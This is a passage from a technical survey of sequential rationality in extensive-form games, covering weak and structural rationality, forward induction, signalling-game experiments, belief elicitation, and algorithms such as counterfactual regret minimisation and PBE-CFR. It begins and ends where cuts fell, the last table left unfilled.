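| Bonanno's perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Only the most plausible histories are possible, with Bayes' rule at each level of plausibility | Yes | Yes |
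| Merotto and Wolitzky's concept | All beliefs come from one conditional probability system | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium with Watson's plain consistency | Players update independent parts of the strategy profile separately, using Bayes' rule for each part where it applies | No | Yes |
| Sequential equilibrium | Beliefs are limits of Bayesian beliefs under vanishing, independent mistakes | No | Yes |

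## Disputes about information sets that should not be reached

In the redrawn entry game, a player 1 who chooses Out must still have a good plan for what to do after In. Player 1 will never use that plan, and some game theorists doubt that a theory of rational choice should restrict it. Game theorists also disagree about what a surprised player should conclude, and about whether anyone could check what such a player believes.

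### Plans for positions that a player has ruled out

Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, proposed a less demanding condition, weak sequential rationality. A strategy σᵢ has to be a best response only at the information sets that σᵢ does not itself rule out. These are the sets that play could reach, for some behaviour of the other players, while player i follows σᵢ. (The word "weak" relaxes the optimality condition here. In Osborne's weak sequential equilibrium it relaxes the condition on beliefs.)

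The weaker condition still eliminates F in both versions of the entry game. Player 1's choice of Out keeps play from reaching player 2's information set, so player 2's strategy must be a best response there.

Player 1's plan in the redrawn game can be weakly sequentially rational without being sequentially rational. Suppose player 1 plans Out and then B, and player 2 plans r. Player 1's plan is not sequentially rational, because A is better than B at ⟨In⟩. It is weakly sequentially rational, because Out rules out ⟨In⟩ and is worth 2, more than player 1 could get by entering. Since player 1 plans B, Kreps-Wilson consistency requires player 2 to be certain of B after entry, and r is the best reply. Weak sequential rationality therefore still allows Out in the redrawn tree, although the strategies are not subgame perfect.

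Reny notes that this condition is closely related to Selten's perfect equilibrium applied to the payoff table, where players slip from one complete plan to another. In the example, if player 1 slips from Out to "In, then B" more often than to "In, then A", player 2 has good reason to play r.

Reny was motivated by the difficulty of justifying sequentially rational behaviour in subgames that players can reach only by violating sequential rationality. *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games* (Siniscalchi, 2022) illustrates this difficulty with a three-move game. The players take turns to stop or continue, starting with player 1, and see every move.

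| Where play ends | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 2, 1 |
| Player 2 stops | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 stops at the last move | 4, 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3, 6 |

By backward induction, player 1 would stop at the last move, so player 2 would stop before that, and player 1 stops at once. But player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has given up a payoff of 2 for an expected payoff of 0. Player 2 may then doubt that player 1 will choose well at the last move. If player 2 thinks player 1 will continue again with probability q, continuing is worth

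3(1 − q) + 6q = 3 + 3q

to player 2, which is more than the 4 from stopping if q exceeds 1/3. Player 1 might even count on this doubt. If player 2 continues with probability above 1/2, player 1 does better by continuing and then stopping than by stopping at once. A first move that looked irrational may have been sensible after all.

Defenders of the full condition reply that the other players still need to predict what a player would do at information sets her own strategy rules out. In the redrawn entry game, player 2 cannot choose between l and r without predicting player 1's route, and expecting B means expecting player 1 to make a second mistake. Siniscalchi, who adopts Reny's condition, accepts that a strategy's instructions at ruled-out sets can serve as these predictions. Like Osborne and Rubinstein, he reads them as beliefs rather than as part of player i's own decision.

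On that view, the dispute is about what player 2 may believe about a player who has just made an unexpected move. Reny shows that extra restrictions on beliefs can restore the backward induction outcomes in games with perfect information, for almost all payoffs. For games with hidden moves, however, Reny gives an example in which sequential rationality does not follow from equilibrium play, even without incredible threats.

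### How far players must foresee their own beliefs

Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021) explain in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* that the two conditions also correspond to different ways of planning. A player who plans forward looks for the best course of action given current beliefs and prepares only for positions that seem possible. After a surprise, the player forms a new belief and plans again. Planning this way is enough for weak sequential rationality, as long as beliefs satisfy updating consistency.

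A player who folds back starts from their own last moves and works towards the present. To do this at every information set, they must know in advance what they would believe at each one, including those they consider impossible to reach. Full sequential rationality therefore assumes much more self-knowledge than rationality only at the information sets a player thinks they could reach.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that, for given beliefs that satisfy updating consistency, any weakly sequentially rational strategy behaves exactly like some fully sequentially rational one. The extra self-knowledge therefore has no visible effect on behaviour. They prove this by keeping the strategy's instructions at the information sets it allows to be reached and replacing the rest with instructions from a fully optimal strategy. In the redrawn entry game, this turns "Out, then B" into "Out, then A",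 and player 1 stays out either way.

But the replacement does not preserve the equilibrium, because σ₁ is also player 2's forecast. When the forecast changes from B to A, player 2 switches to l, and player 1 should then enter.

Rationalizability is a way of analysing games without assuming a shared forecast. It identifies the strategies that are possible if players are rational and reason about each other's rationality. In the version called strong rationalizability, players keep believing that the others are rational as long as the moves they have seen are consistent with that belief.

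In the redrawn entry game, a rational player 1 might choose Out, expecting r, or enter and then choose A, expecting l. No belief makes it rational to enter and then choose B. After entry, player 2 therefore expects A and replies with l, and player 1, foreseeing this, enters. Weak and full sequential rationality lead to the same result because player 2 only has to consider plans that include In, and both conditions require those plans to be optimal at ⟨In⟩.

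Battigalli and colleagues find that stricter conditions on how beliefs change make no difference to strong rationalizability either. In their main example, both players always receive the same payoff. Player 1 chooses Left or Right while player 2 chooses Quit or Continue. Quitting gives 6 after Left and slightly more after Right. If player 2 continues, player 1 sees this and either goes across, which ends the game, or goes down. After down, player 2 chooses ℓ or r without having seen player 1's first move.

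| Player 1's first move | Across | Down, then ℓ | Down, then r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Right | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose player 1 is sure that player 2 will quit, and so chooses Right. Updating consistency lets player 1 give ℓ a probability of 0.3 if Continue follows Left and 0.6 if it follows Right. This is odd, because player 1's own move gives no information about player 2's plans. A stricter condition requires a player to hold the same belief about the others whenever the player has the same information about them. Players who never think about surprises in advance may not notice that they violate this condition.

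One plan for player 1 is to choose Right and to go across after either first move. Across is optimal after Left only if ℓ has probability at most 2/5, and after Right only if ℓ has probability at least 1/2. No probability meets both requirements, so the stricter condition rules out this plan. A plan that goes down after Left but is otherwise the same needs only a probability of at least 1/2, and it leads to the same play because player 1 chooses Right. Under either condition, strong rationalizability leads to Right and Continue, then down and r, for a payoff of 8.

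The stricter condition and updating consistency can give different results if an analyst makes further assumptions about beliefs after a surprise. Suppose quitting gives exactly 6 after either first move. Player 2 is initially certain that player 1 will choose Left and go across, and therefore quits. Suppose also that player 1 would be certain of r if player 2 continued after Left. Under the stricter condition, player 1 must also be certain of r after Right, and would go down. Under updating consistency alone, player 1 might expect ℓ after Right and go across. Battigalli and colleagues show that assumptions only about initial beliefs never produce such differences.

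### A surprise as a mistake or as a choice

The same reasoning applies to the original entry game, where it conflicts with sequential equilibrium. (Out, r) is a sequential equilibrium only if player 2 assigns route B a probability of at least 1/2. But B gives player 1 at most 1, while Out gives 2 and A can give 4, so a rational player 1 would never choose B. If player 2 takes entry to be deliberate, player 2 must conclude that player 1 chose A. Player 2 then replies with l, player 1 does better by entering, and only (A, l) remains.

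This is an example of forward induction, an idea that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed in 1986. As van Damme describes it, players should interpret past actions, whenever possible, as parts of a plan that is optimal for the whole game. Backward induction instead assumes that players will pursue their goals whatever has happened in the past.

A defender of (Out, r) can answer that player 1 expects r. A then gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and B gives 0, so entry by either route is a mistake, and player 2 has no reason to look for a purpose behind it. But this defence requires many accidental entries by route B. Suppose a share m of entries are accidental, a fraction b of those take route B, and all deliberate entries take route A. The probability of B after entry is then mb, and r is a best reply only if mb is at least 1/2. If accidents are equally likely to take either route,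 even a small share of deliberate entries makes l the better reply.

In the entry game, forward induction rules out some of the beliefs that Kreps-Wilson consistency allows. In other games, it contradicts the only consistent belief. Siniscalchi discusses a game in which player 1 chooses between In and an outside option, Out, which gives payoffs (2, 2). After In, both players simultaneously choose X or Y. They get (3, 1) if both choose X, (1, 3) if both choose Y, and (0, 0) otherwise.

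In one sequential equilibrium, player 1 chooses Out and both players plan Y. Since player 1 plans Y, consistency requires player 2 to expect Y after In. But In followed by Y gives player 1 at most 1, less than the 2 from Out. By forward induction, if player 1 gives up that 2, she must be aiming for the 3 from X, so player 2 should choose X as well.

Milchtaich points out that in this kind of inference, player 2 sees one departure from the equilibrium, the choice of In, and infers a second that nobody has seen, the choice of X over Y. The inference also conflicts with Selten's principle that everything outside a subgame is strategically irrelevant once play has reached it. Forward induction gives a reason to prefer X to Y only because Out was available, so a payoff that player 1 has already given up determines how both players should continue.

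### Signalling games in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these ideas mainly with signalling games, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player responds. A standard example is the Beer-Quiche game. Player 1 is weak with probability 0.1 and strong with probability 0.9, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the breakfast but not the type, and decides whether to duel. Player 2 gets 1 for duelling a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

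| Type and breakfast | No duel | Duel |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, quiche | 3 | 1 |
| Weak, beer | 2 | 0 |
| Strong, quiche | 2 | 0 |
| Strong, beer | 3 | 1 |

There are two sequential equilibria in pure strategies. In one, both types choose beer and player 2 would duel only after quiche. In the other, both choose quiche and player 2 would duel only after beer. The quiche equilibrium requires player 2 to think that an unexpected beer drinker is at least as likely to be weak as strong.

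The equilibrium dominance test, or intuitive criterion, rejects that belief. A weak player 1 gets 3 in the quiche equilibrium and could get at most 2 from beer, while a strong one gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. Beer must therefore come from the strong type, and player 2 should not duel. This test relies on a stronger premise than the argument about the entry game. In that game, B is worse than Out whatever player 2 does, whereas beer is worse for the weak type only if that type is sure of its equilibrium payoff from quiche.

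Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, tested two kinds of simple signalling game. One kind had two Nash equilibria, only one of them sequential. The other had two sequential equilibria, only one of which satisfied equilibrium dominance. They varied the payoffs within each kind without changing the set of equilibria. If participants had chosen by these criteria alone, the variations should not have mattered. But they observed the more refined equilibrium more often with some payoffs and the less refined one more often with others.

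They attributed this to participants forming beliefs from what they see in early rounds. A change to the Beer-Quiche payoffs shows how this could work. Suppose player 1 at first considers a duel equally likely after either breakfast. With the payoffs above, quiche is worth 2 and beer 1 to the weak type, and the reverse to the strong type. Player 2 learns that quiche eaters are weak and starts to duel with them. The weak type then switches to beer, and play reaches the beer equilibrium.

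If the weak type's payoff from quiche and a duel falls to −3, the strong type's rises to 2, and the strong type's payoff from beer and a duel falls to 0, the two pure equilibria stay the same and equilibrium dominance still rejects the quiche equilibrium. Early on, however, the weak type now prefers beer (worth 1, against 0 for quiche), and the strong type prefers quiche (worth 2, against 1.5 for beer). Player 2 learns to duel with beer drinkers, the weak type switches to quiche, and play settles on the equilibrium that the criterion rejects. Player 2's belief about beer drinkers comes from experience, and once everyone eats quiche, Player 2 makes no new observations that could correct it.

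*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* compares Brandts and Holt's account with a more general model of learning. Their account correctly predicts the direction in which participants switch strategies but does not capture how quickly they switch, which the general model predicts better.

Other experiments also give mixed support to the refinements. In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter compared each refinement with the next stricter one in a series of games. Participants tended to select the more refined equilibrium up to divinity, a concept stricter than the intuitive criterion, although one game produced an anomaly. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms that knew their own value could buy a costly signal before investors bid for their shares. Equilibrium dominance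 often predicted poorly when another sequential equilibrium was better for everyone. Investors based their bids mainly on the signals firms had chosen in earlier rounds.

These results support forward induction as a description of how people play some games, but not as a general law. They also show that people's beliefs after a surprise can depend on history that is not in the game tree.

### Can anyone observe these beliefs?

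An experimenter can normally measure a belief by offering a bet. If someone prefers a bet that pays 1 when an event happens over a sure payment of 0.5, they must give the event a probability of at least 1/2. Siniscalchi argues that sequential rationality makes it impossible to measure many of the beliefs it depends on in this way.

In one equilibrium of the outside-option game, player 1 chooses Out and both players plan Y. An experimenter cannot learn what player 2 would expect after In by offering a bet at that point, because play never gets there. Asking for player 2's initial beliefs does not help either, because they give In a probability of zero.

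Player 1's expectation about player 2 is hard to measure for a different reason. At the start of the game, the experimenter could offer player 1 a bet on player 2's choice, but player 1 then chooses Out, so player 2 never makes that choice. Player 1 knows the bet will never be settled and so has no reason to bet honestly.

Occasionally forcing play into the subgame to solve the problem could alter the beliefs in question. If the experimenter removed Out, for example, player 2 could no longer infer anything from player 1's decision not to take it.

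Siniscalchi's solution begins with a stronger optimality condition, structural rationality. A player has a belief about the others' strategies at the start of the game and at each of the player's own information sets. A perturbation of these beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions over the others' strategies. Each distribution must leave all the player's information sets possible, and the conditional beliefs implied by the distributions must converge to the player's actual beliefs. A strategy is structurally rational if, for some perturbation, it maximises expected payoff at the start of the game under every distribution in the sequence.

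In the entry game, suppose player 2 is certain of Out but would give A a probability of 1/4 after entry. One perturbation gives Out probability 1 − ε, A probability ε/4 and B probability 3ε/4, with ε shrinking to zero. At the start of the game,

F is worth 2(1 − ε),

l is worth 2(1 − ε) + 1.5ε,

r is worth 2(1 − ε) + 2.5ε.

However small ε is, r is strictly best. Player 2 now has a reason to plan well for entry before the game begins, even though entry seems practically impossible.

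The idea resembles Selten's small mistakes, but it does not assume one theory of how surprises arise. Different perturbations of the same beliefs can justify different strategies. Siniscalchi proves that structural rationality implies weak sequential rationality, and that the converse holds for almost all payoffs. The converse fails in the three-move game if player 1 gets 2 instead of 0 when player 2 stops. If player 1 is certain that player 2 would stop, player 1 expects 2 from either stopping at once or continuing. Both are weakly sequentially rational. Only continuing with a plan to stop at the last move is structurally rational, because player 2 might continue and let player 1 get 4.

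With structurally rational players, the experimenter can measure beliefs as follows:

1. Each player reports a complete strategy and chooses between a bet on the others' strategies and a sure payment. Both are cancelled if the others' reported strategies make the relevant information set impossible to reach.
2. The experimenter picks one player at random to play the game and carries out the reported strategies of the others.
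3. That player receives one of three prizes, each with probability 1/3. They are the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, and a small bonus if the player's moves match their report. The other players receive a fixed amount.

The bonus gives players a reason to report what they really plan to do. The experimenter settles bets using these reports, which are visible even when the planned moves never happen. In the outside-option game, player 1 can bet on player 2's choice between X and Y and collect any winnings even after choosing Out.

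Player 2's bet on what player 1 would do after In is harder to interpret, because the experimenter cancels it if player 1 reports Out. Suppose player 2 would be certain of Y after In, and can either bet on Y or take a sure payment of 0.5. Under a perturbation that gives In a small probability δ, the bet is worth almost δ and the sure payment is worth 0.5δ, so a structurally rational player 2 bets on Y. A player 2 who is only sequentially rational expects both to be cancelled, and so may choose either. Siniscalchi describes a sequential equilibrium in which player 2 takes the 0.5 despite being certain of Y after In.

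The method therefore reveals people's beliefs only if they care about possibilities they consider almost impossible. The incentive is strict in theory, but it can be too small for a real participant to notice.

### Requiring optimality under every admissible belief

Because these beliefs are arbitrary, Milchtaich defines a solution that does not depend on them, so an analyst does not have to choose or measure them. A strategy profile σ is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if (σ, μ) is a sequential equilibrium for every belief system μ that is consistent with σ in the Kreps-Wilson sense.

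In the original entry game, every p is consistent with Out, and no reply is optimal for every p, so (Out, r) fails, as do the mixtures that keep player 1 out. The equilibrium (A, l) passes because the only consistent belief is p = 1. Milchtaich's condition selects the same equilibrium as forward induction here, without any claim about why player 1 might enter.

Milchtaich shows that a plan is optimal under every consistent belief if it is optimal under the beliefs that come from the smallest explanations of how play reached the information set. An explanation is a set of unplanned actions, and it is smallest if no smaller part of it would be enough to reach the information set. In the entry game, one smallest explanation is that player 1 chose A, which gives p = 1, and the other is that player 1 chose B, which gives p = 0. Every other consistent belief is an average of such beliefs, and a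 plan that is optimal under each of them is also optimal under their averages.

The condition does not replace forward induction in general. In the outside-option game, the equilibrium with Out and Y satisfies it because only one belief is consistent with that equilibrium. In the Beer-Quiche game, both pure equilibria fail because an unexpected breakfast could come from either type. If the intuitive criterion first removes the unreasonable beliefs, the beer equilibrium passes. Restricting beliefs therefore makes it easier for a profile to be an agnostic equilibrium but harder for it to be a sequential equilibrium.

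A more serious drawback is that some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Suppose player 1's payoff from Out in the entry game is 5. Player 1 should then stay out, but still no reply is optimal for player 2 under every belief. Milchtaich's remedy lets a solution leave some actions open. In this game, the solution is the set of all profiles in which player 1 chooses Out, whatever player 2's reply. A solution may exclude a player's strategy only if it keeps another that does at least as well at each of the player's information sets, against every profile in the set and under every admissible belief.

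This can still give precise predictions. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue or a yellow box. Player 1 knows which box it is in and names a price for the information. Player 2 can pay and open the right box, or refuse and then either open one of the boxes or toss a coin to choose. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, player 1 can receive any amount from 0 to 1/2. For example, the price can be 0.2 if player 2 would refuse any other price and open the blue box, believing that an unexpected price means the dollar is there.

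Under Milchtaich's condition, player 2 cannot rely on that belief. At an unexpected price of 0.4, buying is worth 0.6. Opening the blue box is worth nothing if the money is in the yellow one, and a coin toss is worth only 0.5. Every way of refusing is worse than buying under some belief, so the solution cannot rule out that player 2 would pay 0.4. It therefore cannot rule out that player 1 would ask for 0.4, and a payoff of 0.2 is no longer a definite prediction. The same argument applies to every amount below 1/2. At prices above 1/2, a coin toss is better than buying whatever player 2 believes, so 1/2 is the only definite payoff for player 1 that the condition supports.

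## Checking and computing sequential rationality

Testing whether a fully specified assessment (σ, μ) is sequentially rational takes only arithmetic, though game theorists may disagree about whether its beliefs are reasonable. Finding an assessment that passes is harder. One method finds every sequential equilibrium but works only for very small games, while others find a single assessment in larger games.

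### A checking procedure

Konicki and colleagues write the single-action test as a loop over information sets, with a second loop over actions inside it:

1. Take an information set I and compute the believed utility of the mover's plan, U^B(σ, μ | I).
2. For each action a at I, compute its believed utility, U^B(σ, μ | I, a).
3. If any action is worth more than the plan, reject the assessment.
4. Otherwise move to the next information set, and accept the assessment when none remain.

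In one assessment of the entry game, player 1 plays Out, and player 2 plans r and gives route A probability p = 1/4.

| Information set | Plan | Actions | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 2 | Out 2, A 1, B 0 | 0 |
| {⟨A⟩, ⟨B⟩} | 2.5 | F 0, l 1.5, r 2.5 | 0 |

No action gives a higher believed utility than the plan, so the procedure accepts the plan. If p were 3/4, it would reject the plan at the second information set, because l would give a higher believed utility than r.

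The comparison must come after the sum over all the histories in I is complete. In the pseudocode of Konicki and colleagues it comes after each history, but if payoffs can be negative, a partial sum may exceed the plan's value even when the full sum does not.

Their pseudocode also goes through every terminal history for each history in I, once for the plan and once for each action. In the entry game, this requires 4 × 7 = 28 products at the root and 2 × 4 × 7 = 56 at player 2's set, most of them zero. A single pass from the ends of the tree to the root, storing Uᵢ(σ | h) for every player and history, takes less computation. Each action value is then a short weighted sum of stored numbers. For a given number of players, the total work is proportional to the number of branches in the tree, which is nine here.

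The single-action test is conclusive only if each player's later beliefs follow from earlier ones. Testing whole plans doesn't require this, and a program can do it without listing the plans. Given an information set I and the belief there, the program weights each later history by the probability of reaching it from I if player i takes the actions that lead to it. It then works back from player i's last information sets, choosing at each one the action with the highest weighted payoff.

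In the Stop/Continue game, even odds at the first set give weights of 0.45 and 0.05 to the two histories at the second. A then contributes 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and B contributes 0.45 × 20 = 9, so B is the best continuation. Continuing is worth 9, so the program rejects "Stop, then A", which is worth 5. The calculation revisits a part of the tree once for each earlier information set of the same player. If no player moves more than m times on any path, the work grows by a factor of at most about m, even when there are millions of plans.

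Numerical solutions rarely pass either test exactly. Researchers therefore usually report the largest gain that remains, which they call regret.

### All sequential equilibria as one system of equations

Graf and colleagues treat the action probabilities and beliefs as unknowns and write down conditions that hold exactly at the sequential equilibria. Some conditions require that probabilities are not negative and add up to 1. The support condition gives one inequality and one equation for each action. All of these are polynomial equations and inequalities, because computing believed utility takes only addition and multiplication of probabilities and payoffs.

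Consistency is harder to express this way, since its definition refers to infinite sequences of fully mixed strategies. Graf and colleagues build on a result of Kohlberg and Reny from 1997. In a fully mixed profile of the entry game, Bayes' rule makes the ratio of player 2's beliefs equal to the ratio of player 1's action probabilities. Multiplying out the fractions gives

σ(B) × μ(⟨A⟩ | I) = σ(A) × μ(⟨B⟩ | I).

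The equation is defined even when some probabilities are zero. If player 1 chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2, then p = 0.6. If player 1 stays out for certain, both sides are zero, so every p satisfies the equation. The same equation holds in the redrawn game, where σ(A) and σ(B) are the probabilities of A and B after In. If player 1 plans to play Out but would choose A after In, then σ(A) = 1 and σ(B) = 0, so the belief in B must be zero.

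Other equations link beliefs at different information sets. In Bonanno's example of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium that is not sequential, player 3 has four information sets with two histories each. The belief ratio at each set is a ratio of products of action probabilities. Multiplying the ratios at the first and fourth sets gives the same result as multiplying those at the second and third, so the action probabilities drop out:

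μ(⟨b, g⟩) μ(⟨c, h⟩) μ(⟨e, r⟩) μ(⟨d, s⟩) = μ(⟨d, r⟩) μ(⟨e, s⟩) μ(⟨c, g⟩) μ(⟨b, h⟩).

Player 3 assigns zero probability to ⟨c, h⟩, which makes the left side zero, but assigns positive probability to all four histories on the right. The assessment is therefore inconsistent.

Every consistent assessment satisfies all equations of this kind, because they hold along the sequence of fully mixed profiles and therefore in the limit. Kohlberg and Reny proved the converse, that an assessment satisfying all of them is consistent. The ratios can be combined in infinitely many ways, but a finite list of the resulting equations implies the rest. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the useful combinations then form cones, which are regions bounded by flat faces that meet at a point. The edges of these cones give the finite list.

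Finding the edges can take a long time because the number of cones can be as high as 3^M. To get M, count the actions in the game, then add one for every two histories that a player cannot tell apart. In the entry game, M is 7, so there are up to 2,187 cones. Only actions A and B matter for consistency, and dropping the others lowers the limit to 3³ = 27. In Kuhn poker, the players have 24 actions and there are 12 pairs, so the limit before any such reduction is at least 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

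The one-shot deviation principle holds for consistent beliefs, so the solutions of the whole system are exactly the sequential equilibria. Graf and colleagues solve the system with cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an algorithm that divides the solutions into cells. Within a cell, each unknown has a range that depends only on the unknowns listed before it, so a user can choose values one at a time, in that order, and always get an equilibrium.

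The example is the game also used to show that a plan can be suboptimal even when no single change improves it. Player 1 makes a hidden choice and gets 0 whatever happens. Player 2 can continue to a second decision, between e and f. If x is the probability of player 1's first action, player 2 assigns that action probability x at both information sets. Player 2 continues in every equilibrium. The program returns three cells.

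| x | Player 2's second decision | Player 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | f | 2 − x |
| 2/3 | any mixture of e and f | 4/3 |
| above 2/3 | e | 2x |

These are exact descriptions of infinitely many equilibria. The method also works when a payoff or a chance probability is left as an unknown, so one computation can solve a family of games.

However, the running time of the decomposition is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns, so each extra unknown can roughly square it. We can remove one unknown from each probability distribution, since the probabilities add up to 1. This leaves five unknowns in the entry game but 24 in Kuhn poker. Graf and colleagues' program handles Selten's horse and small signalling games, but they mention Kuhn poker only as a goal for future work.

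### Following a path to one equilibrium

A user who needs only one equilibrium can avoid solving the whole system. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* presents a numerical method that starts from an artificial game that is easy to solve and gradually changes it into the real one.

The method uses a new definition of sequential equilibrium with two small positive numbers, γ and ε. Players use every action with positive probability, and their beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If an action's believed utility is more than γ below that of another action at the same information set, its probability must be at most ε. The limits as ε and then γ go to zero are exactly the sequential equilibria. Setting γ to zero from the start corresponds to Selten's perfect equilibrium. A positive γ makes the definition more tolerant than Selten's. If an action is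 worse only because of vanishing mistakes, its shortfall eventually drops below γ, and the cap of ε on its probability no longer applies. The definition needs to test only one action at a time.

In the artificial game, a number t measures the distance from the real game. The real payoffs have weight 1 − t, and staying close to an arbitrary starting strategy has weight t. At t = 1, players care only about staying close to that strategy, so the solution is obvious. Players also make small mistakes that vanish as t falls to 0, so Bayes' rule determines every belief until t reaches 0. The solutions form a smooth path that leads to a sequential equilibrium at t = 0. A computer follows the path by repeatedly taking a step in its current direction and then correcting the error, stopping when t is below 0.00001.

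The main comparison is with an earlier path-following method by Theodore Turocy, available in the game theory software Gambit. In one test game, the only sequential equilibrium includes probabilities of 2/7 (about 0.285714) and 1/8 (0.125). Gambit returned 0.284830 and 0.125367, and the new method returned 0.285710 and 0.125000.

The method also solved randomly generated games with payoffs from −10 to 10, ten games of each size. In one group of two-player games, one player had 43 information sets and the other had 85, with two actions at each. Kuhn poker has only 12 information sets in total. The faster of two versions of the method solved these games in 11 minutes on average. It took 37 minutes on average for games with seven players, and over two hours for the slowest. Such speeds are not guaranteed in general, because following paths of this kind can be as hard as any problem that a computer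 can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

A single run also does not show whether other equilibria exist. In the entry game, it would end at either an equilibrium in which player 1 enters or one in which player 1 stays out, without showing that the other exists.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and co-workers introduced in 2007, learns a strategy by repeatedly playing against itself. Players start by choosing every action with equal probability. After each iteration, the program calculates how much better each action would have done than the player's current mixture and adds the difference to a running total for that action. In the next iteration, players use a rule called regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their totals and treats negative totals as zero. The program outputs an average of the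 strategies over all iterations. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

CFR measures actions by counterfactual value, the quantity calculated earlier for the entry game. Let P₋ᵢ(h) be the product of the probabilities of all moves along h except player i's own, and let P₋ᵢ(I) be the sum of these products over the histories in I. This sum is the probability of reaching I if player i does everything possible to get there. The counterfactual value of action a is

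v(a | I) = Σ P₋ᵢ(h) Uᵢ(σ | ⟨h, a⟩), over all h in I.

When P₋ᵢ(I) is positive, player i's own actions cancel out of the conditional probabilities, so the Bayesian belief is

μ(h | I) = P₋ᵢ(h) / P₋ᵢ(I).

Replacing P₋ᵢ(h) in the counterfactual value with P₋ᵢ(I) μ(h | I) gives

v(a | I) = P₋ᵢ(I) Σ μ(h | I) Uᵢ(σ | ⟨h, a⟩) = P₋ᵢ(I) U^B(σ, μ | I, a).

Counterfactual value is thus believed utility multiplied by the probability that the moves of chance and the other players allow play to reach I. This probability is the same for every action at I, so when it is positive, both measures rank the actions in the same order.

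They agree even at some sets that play never reaches. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, player 1 holds the queen, checks, and then faces a bet. The weights are 1/6 for the king and 1/18 for the jack, so P₋₁(I) = 2/9. Calling has a believed utility of −1 and a counterfactual value of

1/6 × (−2) + 1/18 × 2 = −2/9.

Player 1's own probability of checking does not appear, so CFR can still learn what to do there if player 1 never checks.

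However, if chance or the other players' strategies make the information set unreachable, every action there has a counterfactual value of zero, so the running totals stop changing and CFR gives no guidance.

A zero-sum variant of the entry game shows what can go wrong. Player 1 gets 5 from Out. After entry by either route, player 1 gets 3 if player 2 replies with F, 0 if player 2 replies with l, and 1 if player 2 replies with r. So l is player 2's best reply whichever route player 1 took.

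In the first iteration each action has probability 1/3, and CFR gives l a total of 8/9, r a total of 2/9 and F a negative total. Player 2 therefore switches to l with probability 4/5 and r with probability 1/5. If both players update at the same time, player 1 switches to Out with certainty and never has a reason to enter again. Player 2's totals then stop changing, so r keeps its probability of 1/5 however long the program runs. The result is a Nash equilibrium but is not sequentially rational under any belief.

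### Replacing counterfactual regret with believed regret

Konicki and colleagues' PBE-CFR modifies CFR to search for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It calculates regrets from believed utilities, without multiplying by P₋ᵢ(I), so actions at unreached information sets still receive different scores. They call these regrets "believed regrets".

The program must also update its beliefs after each iteration. It ranks histories by plausibility using the new strategies. At reached information sets it applies Bayes' rule, and at unreached ones it divides the probability equally among the most plausible histories. The final strategy is an unweighted average over iterations, whereas CFR weights each iteration by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

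In the zero-sum example, player 2 again starts by moving to a mixture of l with probability 4/5 and r with probability 1/5. Player 1 then stays out, and the program assigns belief 1/2 to each route. For player 2, the mixture is worth −0.2, l is worth 0 and r is worth −1. The total for r falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − 0.8, which is negative, so player 2 plays only l from the third iteration on, and the share of r in the average shrinks towards zero.

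Dividing belief equally is a convention that can conflict with the strategies. If player 1 in the redrawn entry game stays out but would choose A with probability 3/4 after In, the program sets p to 1/2. Bonanno's full condition requires p to be 3/4, because it also applies Bayes' rule after unexpected moves.

The running time of PBE-CFR is at most proportional to

T × |H| × |A_max|²,

where T is the number of iterations, |H| is the number of histories and |A_max| is the largest number of actions at any information set. The square comes from ranking the actions that the strategy uses above those it doesn't. With ten actions, five of them in use, there are 25 such comparisons at each history.

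Konicki and colleagues offer a convergence proof for two-player zero-sum games only. It starts from a standard property of regret matching: after T iterations, the average believed regret at I is at most

Δ × |A(I)| / √T,

where Δ is the range of the player's payoffs and |A(I)| is the number of actions at I. The proof then says that the averaged strategy, with its own beliefs, has no more regret than this. Finally, it uses the one-shot deviation principle to extend the result from single actions to whole plans, although the program does not ensure that beliefs meet the principle's condition.

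The middle step, which Konicki and colleagues say holds by definition, also needs more support because it fails for some sequences of strategies. Suppose player 2 has the usual payoffs in the entry game and always mixes l and r equally. Player 1 enters by A with probability 0.9 in odd iterations and by B with probability 0.1 in even iterations, and otherwise stays out. The belief in A then alternates between 1 and 0, so l does better than the mixture by 1 in odd iterations and worse by 1 in even ones, and the average regret is zero. But player 1's average strategy chooses A with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.05, so the final belief in A is 0.9. At that belief, l has an expected payoff of 2.8 and the mixture has 2, so the regret is 0.8.

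CFR avoids this problem because its counterfactual weights are nine times as large for the first kind of iteration as for the second. PBE-CFR drops those weights to learn at unreached sets. Its strategies may never behave like the sequence in this example, but the proof does not rule out that behavior.

### Tests on generated games

Konicki and colleagues tested PBE-CFR on games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss, so the proof would not apply to them anyway. The games come from a generalised version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes over several rounds. In each round of the test version, a random event occurs that neither player sees. Player 1 then acts, player 2 sees that action and responds, and both receive randomly generated rewards.

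They built about 1,200 simplified games from a version with three rounds and four actions per move, and about 800 from one with four rounds and five actions. For each solution they recorded the largest gain from changing one action at any information set. The table shows the averages, for games with payoffs of around 10.

| Iterations | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
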